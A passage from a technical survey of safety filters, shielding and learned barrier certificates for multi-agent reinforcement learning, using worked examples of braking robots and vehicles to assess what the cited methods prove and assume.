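with $u$ inside the actuator limits. It leaves an acceptable action unchanged and otherwise makes the smallest correction that satisfies every constraint. For most robot models the constraints are linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic programme that a computer can solve in milliseconds. The time grows with the team, because each pair of robots adds a constraint. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, a third of the time between two actions.

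### Two robots closing at 4 metres per second

Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 metres per second each, and each can change its speed by 2 metres per second squared. Let $g$ be the gap beyond the minimum separation, $v$ the closing speed and $A$ the combined deceleration available. The robots can keep the minimum separation only if $g \ge v^2/(2A)$. If both act, $A = 4$ and they need 2 metres. If only one acts, it must stop and then back away until it matches the other's speed. In that case $A = 2$ and they need 4 metres, so a gap of 3 metres is safe only if both act.

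A suitable barrier function is the highest closing speed that the robots can still cancel in time, minus the actual one:

$$h = \sqrt{2Ag} - v.$$

At a gap of 3 metres, $h$ is 0.90 if both robots act and −0.54 if only one does, so the same positions and speeds are inside the first safe set but outside the second.

If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the robots' decelerations, the barrier condition becomes

$$u_1 + u_2 \ \ge\ \frac{A v}{\sqrt{2Ag}} - \alpha h.$$

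With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the right-hand side is 2.37. If both learned policies output zero acceleration, the smallest correction makes each robot brake at 1.18 metres per second squared. At a gap of 2 metres, the requirement would reach 4, the robots' combined maximum braking. For these two robots, the requirement never exceeds 4 inside the safe set, so an acceptable action always exists.

A central computer can choose $u_1$ and $u_2$ together. If each robot computes its own action, they must agree in advance on how to divide the requirement. An equal split can fail when one robot is weaker. With limits of 3 and 1, the requirement at the edge of the safe set is still 4, and the weaker robot cannot supply its half, which is 2. Dividing the requirement in proportion to the limits gives 3 and 1, which is within both robots' limits.

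A robot may not know its neighbour's braking limit. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) proves that an estimate is sufficient if it never exceeds the true limit. Suppose each robot in the example can brake at 2 but assumes that the other can manage only 1. It then requires a gap of 2.7 metres, which is more than necessary. If it assumed 4, it would accept a gap of 1.3 metres, and the robots could not stop in time even if both braked fully.

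### When the constraints have no common solution

The two robots always have an acceptable action, but adding a third robot can leave them without one. Suppose robot B stands still in a corridor while A approaches from the left and C from the right, each at 4 metres per second. Robots must keep their centres at least 2.5 metres apart, and A and C are each 5.5 metres from B, measured between centres. Each robot can again accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared.

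Every pair passes the barrier test on its own. A and B close at 4 metres per second with 3 metres to spare, as before, and so do B and C. A and C close at 8 metres per second, for which they need 8 metres, and they have 8.5. However, if $b$ is B's acceleration to the right, the two constraints that involve B are

$$u_A + b \ge 2.37, \qquad u_C - b \ge 2.37.$$

Adding them gives $u_A + u_C \ge 4.73$, but A and C can supply only 4 in total. B cannot help, because moving away from one robot takes it towards the other. A and C each need 4 metres to stop but have only 3, so a violation is already unavoidable. With stronger brakes, the same constraints would have a solution.

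Even two robots can reach a state where no available action prevents a collision if the barrier function ignores speed. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe this fault in filters that limit only how much the distance shrinks in the next step. Suppose the rule allows the gap to shrink by at most half in a step of 0.1 seconds. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, the robots cover 0.4 metres per step, so the rule requires no braking until the gap is below 0.8 metres. By then, the robots are well past the point where they could stop in time.

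Gadipudi and colleagues distinguish policies that command velocity from those that command acceleration. A robot with velocity commands can stop at once, so every state in the safe set has an acceptable action. If the policy commands acceleration, the robot may be moving towards an obstacle with no acceleration that satisfies the constraints. For this second case, their filter adds a slack variable, which allows constraint violations but penalises them heavily in the optimisation. The solver then always returns an action, but safety is not guaranteed when the slack is above zero.

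Another approach is to train the policy to avoid such conflicts. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) calculates a conservative estimate of the region where constraints cannot conflict, and trains the agents to minimise the time they spend outside it. A filter handles the remaining collision risks. This should make conflicts rarer but cannot rule them out, because it relies on a learned preference.

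### Deadlock

A safety filter can cause a permanent standstill because it corrects actions as little as possible and standing still satisfies the collision constraint. Suppose two robots meet exactly head-on in an open hall and both policies output commands to drive straight ahead. The constraint depends on how fast the robots approach each other along the line between them, so the smallest correction reduces their forward speed without adding sideways motion. They slow down and stop face to face, even though there is plenty of room to pass on either side.

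A small sideways push breaks this symmetry, and Gadipudi and colleagues build one into their reference controller. The push does not help in a narrow aisle, where one robot has to reverse to let the other through. If standing still satisfies the constraints, a filter that selects the action closest to "forward" will not select "back", so the policy or a planner must supply the command to reverse.

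Penalties for approaching obstacles can make it harder for robots to reach their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL, a method that trains with a filter and also rewards robots for satisfying the barrier condition. With three robots and four obstacles, the robots reached between 0 and 12% of their goals, and they did little better with the filter in place. Every route across the crowded arena passed close to something, so the robots learned to avoid them all. Garg and colleagues list as an open problem how to guarantee that agents both stay safe and reach their goals.

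### MAMPS: accept an action only if everyone can still stop

A simulation can check whether the robots could still stop after the proposed action, which a short-sighted barrier function misses. *MAMPS* (multi-agent model predictive shielding; Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) applies this idea to teams. Its backup controller brakes each robot as hard as possible and then keeps it at rest. A state is recoverable if applying this controller to every robot from that state on brings them all to rest without a violation.

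Recoverable states include those in which robots are moving but still have room to brake. Accepting only actions that lead straight to a state of rest would be simpler, since a team at rest is safe indefinitely, but it would prevent any robot from ever starting to move.

At each step, MAMPS proceeds as follows:

1. Assume that every robot takes the action its learned policy proposes, and calculate the next state.
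2. Simulate the backup controller for all robots from that state, and note which robots fail to stop safely.
3. Switch those robots to the backup controller for the present step, and repeat the check.
4. If the check still fails but identifies no further robot to switch, switch all of them.

The repetition is necessary because a braking robot can become an obstacle. In one example with three robots, the middle one brakes to avoid an obstacle, and the robot on the right would then run into the middle one. MAMPS makes the right-hand robot brake too, while the left-hand robot continues with its learned policy. A simpler shield that treats the team as one machine would stop all three. For ten robots, trying every combination of braking and non-braking robots would take up to 1,024 simulations. MAMPS needs at most 11, though it may brake more robots than necessary.

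By the theorem, if the team starts at rest in a safe state, MAMPS keeps it safe at every later step, for any learned policies. The proof is by induction. If the current state is recoverable, braking all the robots leads to the next state of a simulated run already known to end safely. The algorithm therefore always has at least one acceptable choice, and it only returns a choice whose next state is recoverable.

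The theorem requires a correct, deterministic model and an algorithm that has access to the full joint state, including the obstacles, and can direct every robot. It holds for any policy, so it would also cover training if the shield ran then. Zhang and colleagues trained in a simulator without the shield, using just a penalty for collisions, so their guarantee covers only deployment.

The MAMPS experiments used three and four robots with three or four obstacles, for 500 episodes. The safety rate was the share of robot–episode pairs without a violation. With four robots and four obstacles, it was below 50% for the learned policy alone and 100% with either MAMPS or the simpler shield. Robots using MAMPS often reached their goals about ten times as frequently as those using the simpler shield. With three robots, MAMPS came close to the unshielded policy's rate of reaching goals, but with four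 its rate was much lower. This comparison favors the unshielded policy, because a robot that collided on the way could still count as having reached its goal.

Part of the lost performance is due to the robots' weak brakes. Their top speed is 3 units per second and they can brake at 1 unit per second squared, so they need 4.5 units to stop from top speed, but the arena is only 2 units wide. A shield based on braking must therefore keep them far below top speed whenever something is ahead, even if they could easily steer around it.

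### Connected vehicles

Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches for cars that exchange messages. Their barrier function $B(x)$ is the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route, starting now. At each step $k$, the filter requires

$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

If the two robots 3 metres apart both brake, they stop with 1 metre to spare, so $B = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their next actions may use up at most half a metre of that margin. With $\lambda = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be recoverable, which is the test used in model predictive shielding. When an action fails the test, shielding replaces it with full braking, while Xu and colleagues' filter looks for the closest acceptable acceleration and steering.

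In a recoverable state, full braking always satisfies the condition, so a solution always exists. In the three-robot trap, A and C each overshoot by a metre even if all three robots brake, so $B(x)$ is −1 and the state is not recoverable. If the robots start in a recoverable state, the filter keeps them out of this trap.

The vehicles must also divide the permitted loss of margin. Each vehicle can check its new plan against the other's braking plan and use at most half the permitted loss, but this can fail when both deviate from their braking plans at once. Suppose two robots stand side by side, 1 metre apart, and both choose the empty spot 1 metre in front of the right-hand robot. Each stays at least 1 metre from the other's old position, but they collide at the spot they both chose.

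Xu and colleagues instead fix a line between the two predicted braking positions and limit how far each vehicle may move along it towards the other. Both vehicles compute the same line from one broadcast of positions, speeds and routes per step. Two robots approaching head-on could each use a quarter of a metre of the half metre above. In a queue, the vehicle behind gets the larger share, about 76% if the one ahead is 10 metres away, because the leader would not need half.

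The theorem guarantees that, from a recoverable state, no vehicle hits another or touches its lane boundary at any sampling instant, whatever the learned policy proposes. It assumes that all vehicles run the filter and follow the model exactly, and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. New vehicles may join only if the joint state stays recoverable. The filter acts at the sampling instants, ten times a second, and a car at the speed limit of 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between checks. Because the required clearance between cars is 10 centimetres, the theorem does not exclude a brief contact between checks.

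Xu and colleagues tested eleven filters on ten deliberately unsafe MARL policies in a simulator, with 16 vehicles at a roundabout and 12 at an intersection. They ran each filter 60 times, for one simulated minute per run. The table shows selected results.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the recoverable states | Switches to the backup controller per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their goal per second |
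|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best of the one-step filters | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Braking plans over a fixed horizon, half each | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter, one per vehicle | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |
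| The same filter, computed centrally | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the constraints had no solution, and these filters needed slack in 18 to 59% of steps. The fixed-horizon filter had no collisions but lost its guarantee in almost a quarter of its runs. A test that counted only collisions would have ranked it equal to the filters that kept their guarantees.

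The filters raised the number of vehicles that reached their goals here, because a vehicle that crashed had to start again on a new route. Model predictive shielding switched to full braking about 20 times as often as Xu and colleagues' filter, yet almost as many vehicles reached their goals. Small corrections thus led to fewer abrupt stops, with little sign that they let more vehicles through. Computing the filter in each vehicle took 12.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 80.6 milliseconds centrally. With 20 or more vehicles, the central version took longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

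In a further test, filtered policies replaced 1,264 human drivers recorded by drones at a German roundabout. The simulated vehicles covered 115 km without a collision and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly by entering smaller gaps. The policies became more likely than not to enter when an approaching car was 1.4 seconds away, compared with 3.9 seconds for the human drivers. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so cars already in the roundabout sometimes had to brake for those entering. The ride was also about four times as jerky. Xu and colleagues left out recordings with pedestrians and cyclists, and every car cooperated. The simulator also uses the same equations as the filter, so these tests, like those of finite-state shields, don't show how well the filter works when its model is wrong.

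### Training with a filter and then removing it

A filter can protect training as well as deployment if it runs from the first step. Xu and colleagues first trained their policies in simulation without a filter, with many collisions. They then adapted the policies with the filter running and had no collisions in 20 training runs. Without a filter, policies trained further with the original reward collided 2.3 times per km. The guarantee therefore covers this later training, including on a map new to the policy, but not the initial training.

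Gadipudi and colleagues ran a central filter throughout training and recorded no collisions. A proof supports this result for robots controlled by velocity commands, but for robots controlled by acceleration commands the only evidence is the training record, because the filter uses a slack variable.

A safety filter can hide what the policy has failed to learn. When the filter corrects an unsafe action, the learner observes the harmless outcome of the corrected action and may rate the unsafe one highly. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three robots this way using SAC, a common learning algorithm. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

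Xu and colleagues reduced this effect through additional training that penalized the policies for every correction. Without the filter, collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. With the filter, the share of actions it changed fell from 14% to 6%. Only the filtered policies have a safety guarantee.

Gadipudi and colleagues try to keep some guarantee after removal. Their policy learns only from the corrected actions, and it also imitates the filter in artificial near-collision states that protected training would rarely reach. For velocity-controlled robots they prove that if the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than $\bar\nu$, then

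$$h(x_t) \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha} \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a safety margin of 10 centimetres, the robots can approach each other up to 10 centimetres per second faster than the condition allows without ever touching. A second result bounds the chance of a collision at each step by the size of the training error. It holds only if the training states cover the states the robots visit later. The bound for a whole run is the one-step bound multiplied by the number of steps. For acceleration-controlled robots, the error from acting in discrete steps can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests.

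Without a filter, policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, a third of which involved a single robot. Policies trained with three acceleration-controlled robots and four obstacles collided in 7% of episodes when sixteen robots had to cross, a situation they had not been trained on. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

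### DeepSafeMPC: looking ahead with a learned model

According to Garg and colleagues, shielding methods, in which they include barrier functions and predictive filters, require known dynamics. *DeepSafeMPC* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement by training a neural network on recorded data to predict the next joint state. Learned policies propose a joint action, and an optimiser adjusts it to lower the predicted cost over the next few steps.

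A check based on such predictions is only as reliable as the network. Suppose the network has learned that each of the two robots can brake at 2 metres per second squared, but worn tyres have reduced this to 1.6. At a gap of 2.2 metres, the simulation predicts that the robots will stop safely within 2 metres, but the real robots need 2.5 metres. With a proven limit on the prediction error, engineers could add a matching margin and restore a conditional guarantee.

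Wang and colleagues present two theorems, but neither implies that the real cost stays below its limit. The first is that the prediction error stays bounded, but its proof compares the network with an ideal version of itself, not with the real system. Both versions have bounded outputs, so their difference is bounded even before any training. The second is that the optimiser converges to a local minimum of the predicted cost. The optimisation also minimises the cost without enforcing the limit.

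The experiments use simulated robots whose joints are divided between two agents, so they do not test collisions between separate machines. With the optimiser, the cost fell from over 900 to 600. The paper defines cost in one place as the robot's speed and in another as 1 for each step above a speed limit. Under the second definition, a cost of 600 would still mean 600 steps above the limit. The one-step prediction error fell to 0.0015, but errors can accumulate over several steps, as with Xiao and colleagues' learned model.

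The optimiser runs only once the policies are in use. Wang and colleagues do not impose safety constraints during training or measure the network's uncertainty, and leave both to future work.

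## Safety certificates learned by neural networks

A certificate is a function whose properties, if they hold everywhere required, prove that a controller is safe. One example is the barrier function for two braking robots, which an engineer can derive by hand. There is no general method for deriving a certificate for drones with 12 state variables, limited thrust and changing neighbours. Sum-of-squares programming can compute barrier functions when the equations of motion are polynomials, but the work grows exponentially with the polynomials' degree. A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions and can be trained on simulated states. However, training does not prove that the resulting function has the required properties.

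### The neighbour graph

*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) introduced the graph control barrier function (GCBF), a single function that every agent evaluates on its own surroundings. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) improved the theory and the training.

In GCBF+, an agent's neighbours are the other agents within a sensing radius $R$ and the points where its laser rays hit obstacles. Each neighbour is a node in a graph, and an arrow from the neighbour to the agent carries information such as relative position and velocity. A neural network converts the information from neighbour $j$ into a list of numbers $q_{ij}$. Agent $i$ then combines these lists as

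$$q_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, \psi(q_{ij}),$$

where $\psi$ is a second network and the attention weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much neighbour $j$ matters. A last network turns $q_i$ into the agent's barrier value $h_i$. Because the neighbours enter through a sum, the same networks work for two neighbours or twenty.

A robot's neighbours also change over time, and $h_i$ could jump from 0.1 to −0.1 the moment another robot comes into range. The barrier inequality limits how fast $h_i$ may fall but cannot prevent a jump. The definition of a GCBF therefore requires a neighbour at distance $R$ to have no effect on $h_i$ or its slope.

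### One function for any number of agents

The theorem in *GCBF+* has two main premises. The barrier inequality must hold for every agent in every joint state,

$$\dot h_i + \alpha h_i \ge 0, \qquad \dot h_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\, \dot x_j,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains agent $i$ and its neighbours. And no joint state in which all the $h_i$ are non-negative may contain a collision. Any team that starts with all its $h_i$ non-negative then stays free of collisions forever, whatever its size.

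The proof is by induction over the intervals between changes in the agents' neighbours. Within each interval, the inequality keeps every $h_i$ non-negative, as for an ordinary barrier function. No $h_i$ jumps when neighbours change, so each is still non-negative when the next interval begins.

The inequalities do not depend on the size of the team because each one is local. It involves the agent's neighbours and their actions, which in turn depend on the neighbours' own neighbours. The number of neighbours is also limited, because agents that have not collided cannot overlap. In the GCBF+ experiments, the sensing radius is 0.5 and each agent is a disc of radius 0.05. All the discs in range must fit into a circle of radius 0.55, which has 121 times the area of one disc, so an agent in a plane can have at most 120 neighbours without a collision. A guarantee for "any number of agents" therefore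 has to cover every neighbourhood that can occur, up to that limit.

The 2023 theorem covered only one team size at a time. It also required $h_i$ to be positive in every state without a collision, which is impossible where robots are already too close to stop in time. GCBF+ lets the safe set exclude such states, but it still assumes that agents can sense far enough to have a safe action left when an obstacle comes into view.

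### What the training checks

The GCBF+ algorithm trains two networks together, one for the barrier function and one for the policy. The loss for the barrier function adds up three kinds of error over sampled situations:

$$\eta \sum_{\text{all}} \big[\gamma - \dot h - \alpha h\big]^+ + \sum_{\text{safe}} \big[\gamma - h\big]^+ + \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \big[\gamma + h\big]^+ .$$

Here $[y]^+$ is $y$ if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a weight, and $\gamma = 0.02$ is a small margin. The first sum penalises violations of the barrier inequality. The other sums push $h$ above zero in situations labelled safe and below zero in those labelled unsafe.

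To label a situation, the algorithm simulates what happens under the current policy. It labels the situation "unsafe" if the agent is already in a collision, and "safe" if the agent has no collision over the next 32 steps, just under a second of simulated time. Other situations stay unlabelled. A "safe" label can be wrong, because a collision can become unavoidable more than a second before it happens. Suppose two robots with a combined deceleration of 4 metres per second squared are 7 metres apart and closing at 8 metres per second. They need 8 metres to stop, so even under full braking they collide after 1.3 seconds, when the simulation has already ended. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the simulation to four steps, the safety rate fell.

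During training, a nominal controller steers the agents toward their goals without accounting for collisions, and a central safety filter based on the current $h$ corrects its actions. The policy network learns to imitate the corrected actions from local information. The earlier algorithm imitated the nominal controller itself, so its policy had to compromise between reaching the goal and avoiding collisions.

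Even a loss of zero would not establish the theorem's premises, because the loss is computed only on sampled situations. If training draws a million situations at random and one in ten million violates the inequality, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no violation. A single test run with 1,024 agents and 4,096 steps contains 4.2 million agent-steps. If these were independent draws from the same distribution, about a third of such runs would include a violation.

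Deployed robots use the policy network without the filter, and its output may differ from the filter's, which adds another source of error. The neighbour condition also holds only approximately. GCBF+ computes attention weights with the softmax function, whose outputs are always above zero, so a robot at the edge of the sensing range still has a small effect on $h$. The proof requires the weights to be exactly zero there, whereas Zhang and colleagues show that they approach zero in practice.

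### From eight agents to 1,024

Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with eight agents and tested it with up to 1,024. They define the safety rate as the share of agents that never collide during a run, the reaching rate as the share that arrive at their goals, and the success rate as the share that do both. Agents continue after a collision, so one that collides can still count toward the reaching rate. Each result averages 96 runs, with three trained policies each tested on 32 random layouts.

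In crowded two-dimensional scenes with obstacles, GCBF+ had a success rate above 95%, compared with close to 20% for its predecessor. With nonlinear dynamics, such as those of small drones, its success rate was above 55%, compared with less than 10% for the predecessor. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate of over 80% in tests with more than 1,000 agents. At exactly 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would collide at least once in a run of around two minutes.

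In the two-dimensional obstacle tests, which had one agent per unit of area, each agent had an average of about 0.8 neighbours within sensing range. The tests without obstacles put up to 1,024 agents into a square of side 8, and at that maximum the average is about 12. During training, an agent could have at most seven neighbours, and in a typical random layout most had none. The densest tests therefore measure how well the networks extrapolate to more crowded neighbourhoods than any in training.

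With GCBF+, fewer agents reached their goals as density increased, because the nominal controller could not resolve deadlocks. With InforMARL, a MARL algorithm that penalizes collisions, nearly 100% of agents still reached their goals, but there were many more collisions. On the two nonlinear models, InforMARL's success rate was about 45 percentage points below GCBF+'s. A hand-designed barrier function with a cautious setting was about as safe as GCBF+, but robots using it often failed to reach their goals.

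### DGPPO: a certificate without a model

GCBF+ needs the equations of motion and a nominal controller. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, remove both requirements with an algorithm called DGPPO. It uses the worst future violation under a given policy $\mu$,

$$V^\mu(x) = \max_{k \ge 0}\, c(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps and $c$ is positive in a collision. The sign is the reverse of the one for $h$, so a negative $V^\mu$ means that the run stays safe.

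This quantity cannot rise while the agents follow $\mu$, because the maximum covers fewer and fewer remaining steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is therefore a barrier function in discrete time. From a state with $V^\mu \le 0$, an acceptable action must lead to a state $x'$ with

$$V^\mu(x') \le (1-a)\,V^\mu(x), \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

With the chosen value $a = 0.3$, one step may use up at most 30% of the remaining margin. Xu and colleagues' filter for connected vehicles applies the same condition, using full braking as the policy and calculating the margin by simulation. DGPPO instead trains a network on observed runs to predict the margin under the current policy, so it needs no model.

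The algorithm improves the task reward when a sampled action meets the condition and reduces the violation when it doesn't. The constraint requires the expected violation to be zero and counts only positive violations, so a large margin in one state cannot compensate for a violation in another.

The proof requires the exact $V^\mu$ and assumes that each agent can compute its own value from local observations. That assumption rarely holds exactly, because another robot just out of range may be on a collision course. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to satisfy the constraints in every state through learning. They also assume deterministic dynamics.

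Most of the tests used three agents, and one task used up to seven. The safety rate, the share of agents that are safe for a whole run, was close to 100%. Replacing the learned certificate with a simple hand-written distance function lowered the rate by about 15%. Setting $a$ to 1.2, outside the range that the proof allows, produced an unsafe policy. None of this covers training, when the agents explore without a shield.

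### The epigraph form

Another way to learn safe policies is to change the optimisation problem. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm called Def-MARL, motivated by a weakness of Lagrange multipliers when the permitted violation is zero. The multiplier rises with every violation and never falls, because the total violation cannot drop below zero. As the multiplier grows, the policy updates also grow, and training becomes unstable.

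A very small learning rate for the Lagrange multiplier hides the problem. The DGPPO study found that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code uses a rate of $10^{-7}$. At this rate, a constant excess cost of 1 raises the multiplier by only 0.1 in a million updates, so the multiplier's initial value largely determines the result.

The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. Let $J(\pi)$ be the task cost of a policy and $c(\pi)$ its worst violation, with $c(\pi) \le 0$ if it is safe. The epigraph form replaces "minimise $J$ subject to $c \le 0$" with

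$$\min_z\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{c(\pi),\ J(\pi) - z\} \le 0.$$

The new variable $z$ is a budget for the task cost. For each budget, the inner problem is to find the policy that best meets both the safety limit and the budget. The outer problem is to find the smallest budget for which some policy can meet both.

Suppose two robots can choose between three joint policies. Rushing takes 8 seconds but brings them 0.2 metres too close, braking takes 10 seconds and leaves 0.5 metres to spare, and waiting takes 30 seconds and leaves 2 metres to spare. Each policy's score is the larger of two numbers: its safety violation in metres, which is negative when there is room to spare, and its time minus the budget in seconds. With a budget of 12 seconds, the scores are 0.2, −0.5 and 18, so braking is best and the budget is feasible. The budget can fall to 10 seconds, where braking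 scores 0. At 9 seconds, the scores are 0.2, 1 and 21. The inner problem now selects rushing, but its score is above zero, so the outer problem rejects the budget. If the method failed to detect that the budget was too small, it would use this unsafe policy.

Def-MARL trains policies for a range of budgets, and the agents search for the smallest safe budget while they operate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this search can be distributed, because the team's worst violation is the largest of the agents' individual ones and each agent can check its own. The proof applies to the exact problem, but in operation each agent relies on a network's prediction of its worst violation. If the prediction is too low, the agent accepts a budget that is too small to be safe.

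In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents that act at irregular intervals. Their method trains a network to satisfy a differential equation for the best achievable cost. This cost jumps at the edge of the safe set, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. For example, the two robots closing at 4 metres per second can reach their goals from a gap of 2.01 metres, but cannot avoid a violation from 1.99 metres. The worst violation changes only slightly between the two gaps, so the epigraph form gives the network a continuous function to learn.

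Wang and colleagues state that the function they define is the unique solution of their equation, in a generalised sense that allows kinks. Even if correct, this would establish only what the network should learn, not whether it has learned it. The statement also has a fault when future costs are discounted, because the recursion behind the equation multiplies the worst future violation by the discount factor, while the definition leaves it undiscounted. Suppose a robot drifts towards a wall and will overlap it by 1 metre in ten seconds. By the definition, its worst future violation is 1 metre, both now and one second from now. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the recursion gives a present value of 0.9 metres. Discounting leaves the sign of a violation unchanged, so it need not confuse safe states with unsafe ones, but it makes the size of the margin wrong.

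Wang and colleagues choose the budget during training to avoid searching for it during operation. They use one network that predicts cost and another that predicts the worst violation. If the predicted violation is at most zero, the smallest feasible budget is the predicted cost. If it is positive, no budget is feasible, and the algorithm falls back on a preset limit. Training continues with more weight on safety, but the method has no test that could reject the final policy. In the experiments, budgets that were too small led to many more violations, as the example with the three policies would suggest.

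### Safety and goal-reaching in one equation

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, try to reduce the deadlocks of GCBF+. Their method, HJB-GNN, takes its name from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which describes the lowest total future cost $V$ from each state. For a robot with velocity commands and a suitable choice of units, their formula for the best safe action is

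$$u = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla V + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\nabla h.$$

The first term drives the robot towards its goal and the second away from danger. The multiplier $\lambda$ is zero if the first term already satisfies the barrier inequality, and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it.

Suppose the goal-seeking term would drive a robot at 2 metres per second towards an obstacle, with half a metre to spare. With $h$ equal to that distance and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the inequality allows at most 0.5 metres per second. The formula gives $\lambda = 3$ and a speed of $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, as would a safety filter with the same goal-seeking controller. The two are equivalent in general, because the formula minimises the squared change to the goal-seeking term, weighted by the control cost. The advantage over GCBF+ must therefore come from a better goal-seeking term or from the training.

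Their theorem guarantees that the agents stay safe and that every agent reaches its goal. It assumes a valid GCBF and the exact function $V$, which depends only on the robot's displacement from its goal. The second assumption is a problem when a flat wall stands directly between the robot and its goal. If $V$ ignores the wall, the robot drives straight at it and stops. If $V$ accounts for the detour around the wall, it cannot depend on displacement alone, because a robot with the same displacement but no wall would not need the detour. The guarantee that agents reach their goals is therefore informative only where obstacles do not force a detour.

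Training replaces both functions with neural networks. One of its two phases stops once $V$ falls on average over sampled states, but the theorem requires $V$ to fall in all of them. Even so, the trained policies had higher safety and success rates than GCBF+ in simulations with 256 and 1,024 agents, and the advantage grew with the number of obstacles.

### A claim of zero violations

In the extended abstract *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that their method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints". They train an ordinary MARL policy, freeze it, and add a correction from a second network that imitates a safety filter. Nothing checks the corrected action before the agent takes it, so any error in the imitation reaches the equipment.

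Their own results contradict the claim. The method had a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31.2% for the uncorrected policy, 8.4% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 2.3% for MACPO. MACPO was slightly safer, although its agents covered fewer of their targets (73% against 83%). The meaning of the violation rate is also unclear. Deng and colleagues define it as one minus the arrival rate, but that would give 17%, not 3.3%. If it is the share of time steps with a violation, 3.3% amounts to about seven steps in a full episode of 200.

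They also write that minimising the loss for the barrier inequality ensures that a safe system remains safe indefinitely. This would follow only if the loss were zero in every relevant state, and the abstract does not prove that it is.

| Method | Proved | Assumed | Observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | A valid GCBF keeps a team of any size safe | The inequality holds in every neighbourhood; known dynamics | Over 80% safety rate with more than 1,000 agents |
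| DGPPO | The worst future violation under a policy is a barrier function | Exact values, available from local observations | Close to 100% safety rate with 3 to 7 agents |
| Def-MARL | Agents can solve the outer problem separately | Exact predictions of cost and violation | As safe as the most cautious competitors on eight tasks |
| Continuous-time epigraph method | The target equation has a unique solution, with the fault described above | The networks approximate that solution | Close to the lowest cost and violations among the methods tested |
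| HJB-GNN | Safety and arrival under the exact formula | Exact cost function and a valid GCBF | Safer than GCBF+ with 256 and 1,024 agents |
| Deng and colleagues | Nothing | – | 3.3% violation rate |

### Verifying a neural certificate

To turn a trained function into a certificate, engineers must show that it is negative in every collision state and that the barrier inequality holds throughout the safe set under the trained policy. If they show this for every possible neighbourhood, the GCBF theorem extends the result to teams of any size, so they don't have to verify 1,000 agents as one system.

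One approach is to bound the network's output over a whole region of states at once. Suppose a tiny network computes the left-hand side of the inequality as

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

where $x$ is a distance between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Over the full range, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at least −1. That is inconclusive. Now split the range at 0.5. In the lower half, the second term is zero and $y$ is at least 0. In the upper half, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so $y$ is again at least 0. The two halves together prove the inequality for infinitely many states. Larger networks need many more splits, because the bounds become looser with every layer.

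A constraint solver instead searches for a counterexample, such as a state in the safe set where the inequality fails. It treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, and ruling out every combination of cases proves the inequality. If the solver finds a counterexample, engineers can add that state to the training data and try again, though this process isn't guaranteed to end. With $k$ ReLUs there can be up to $2^k$ combinations. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

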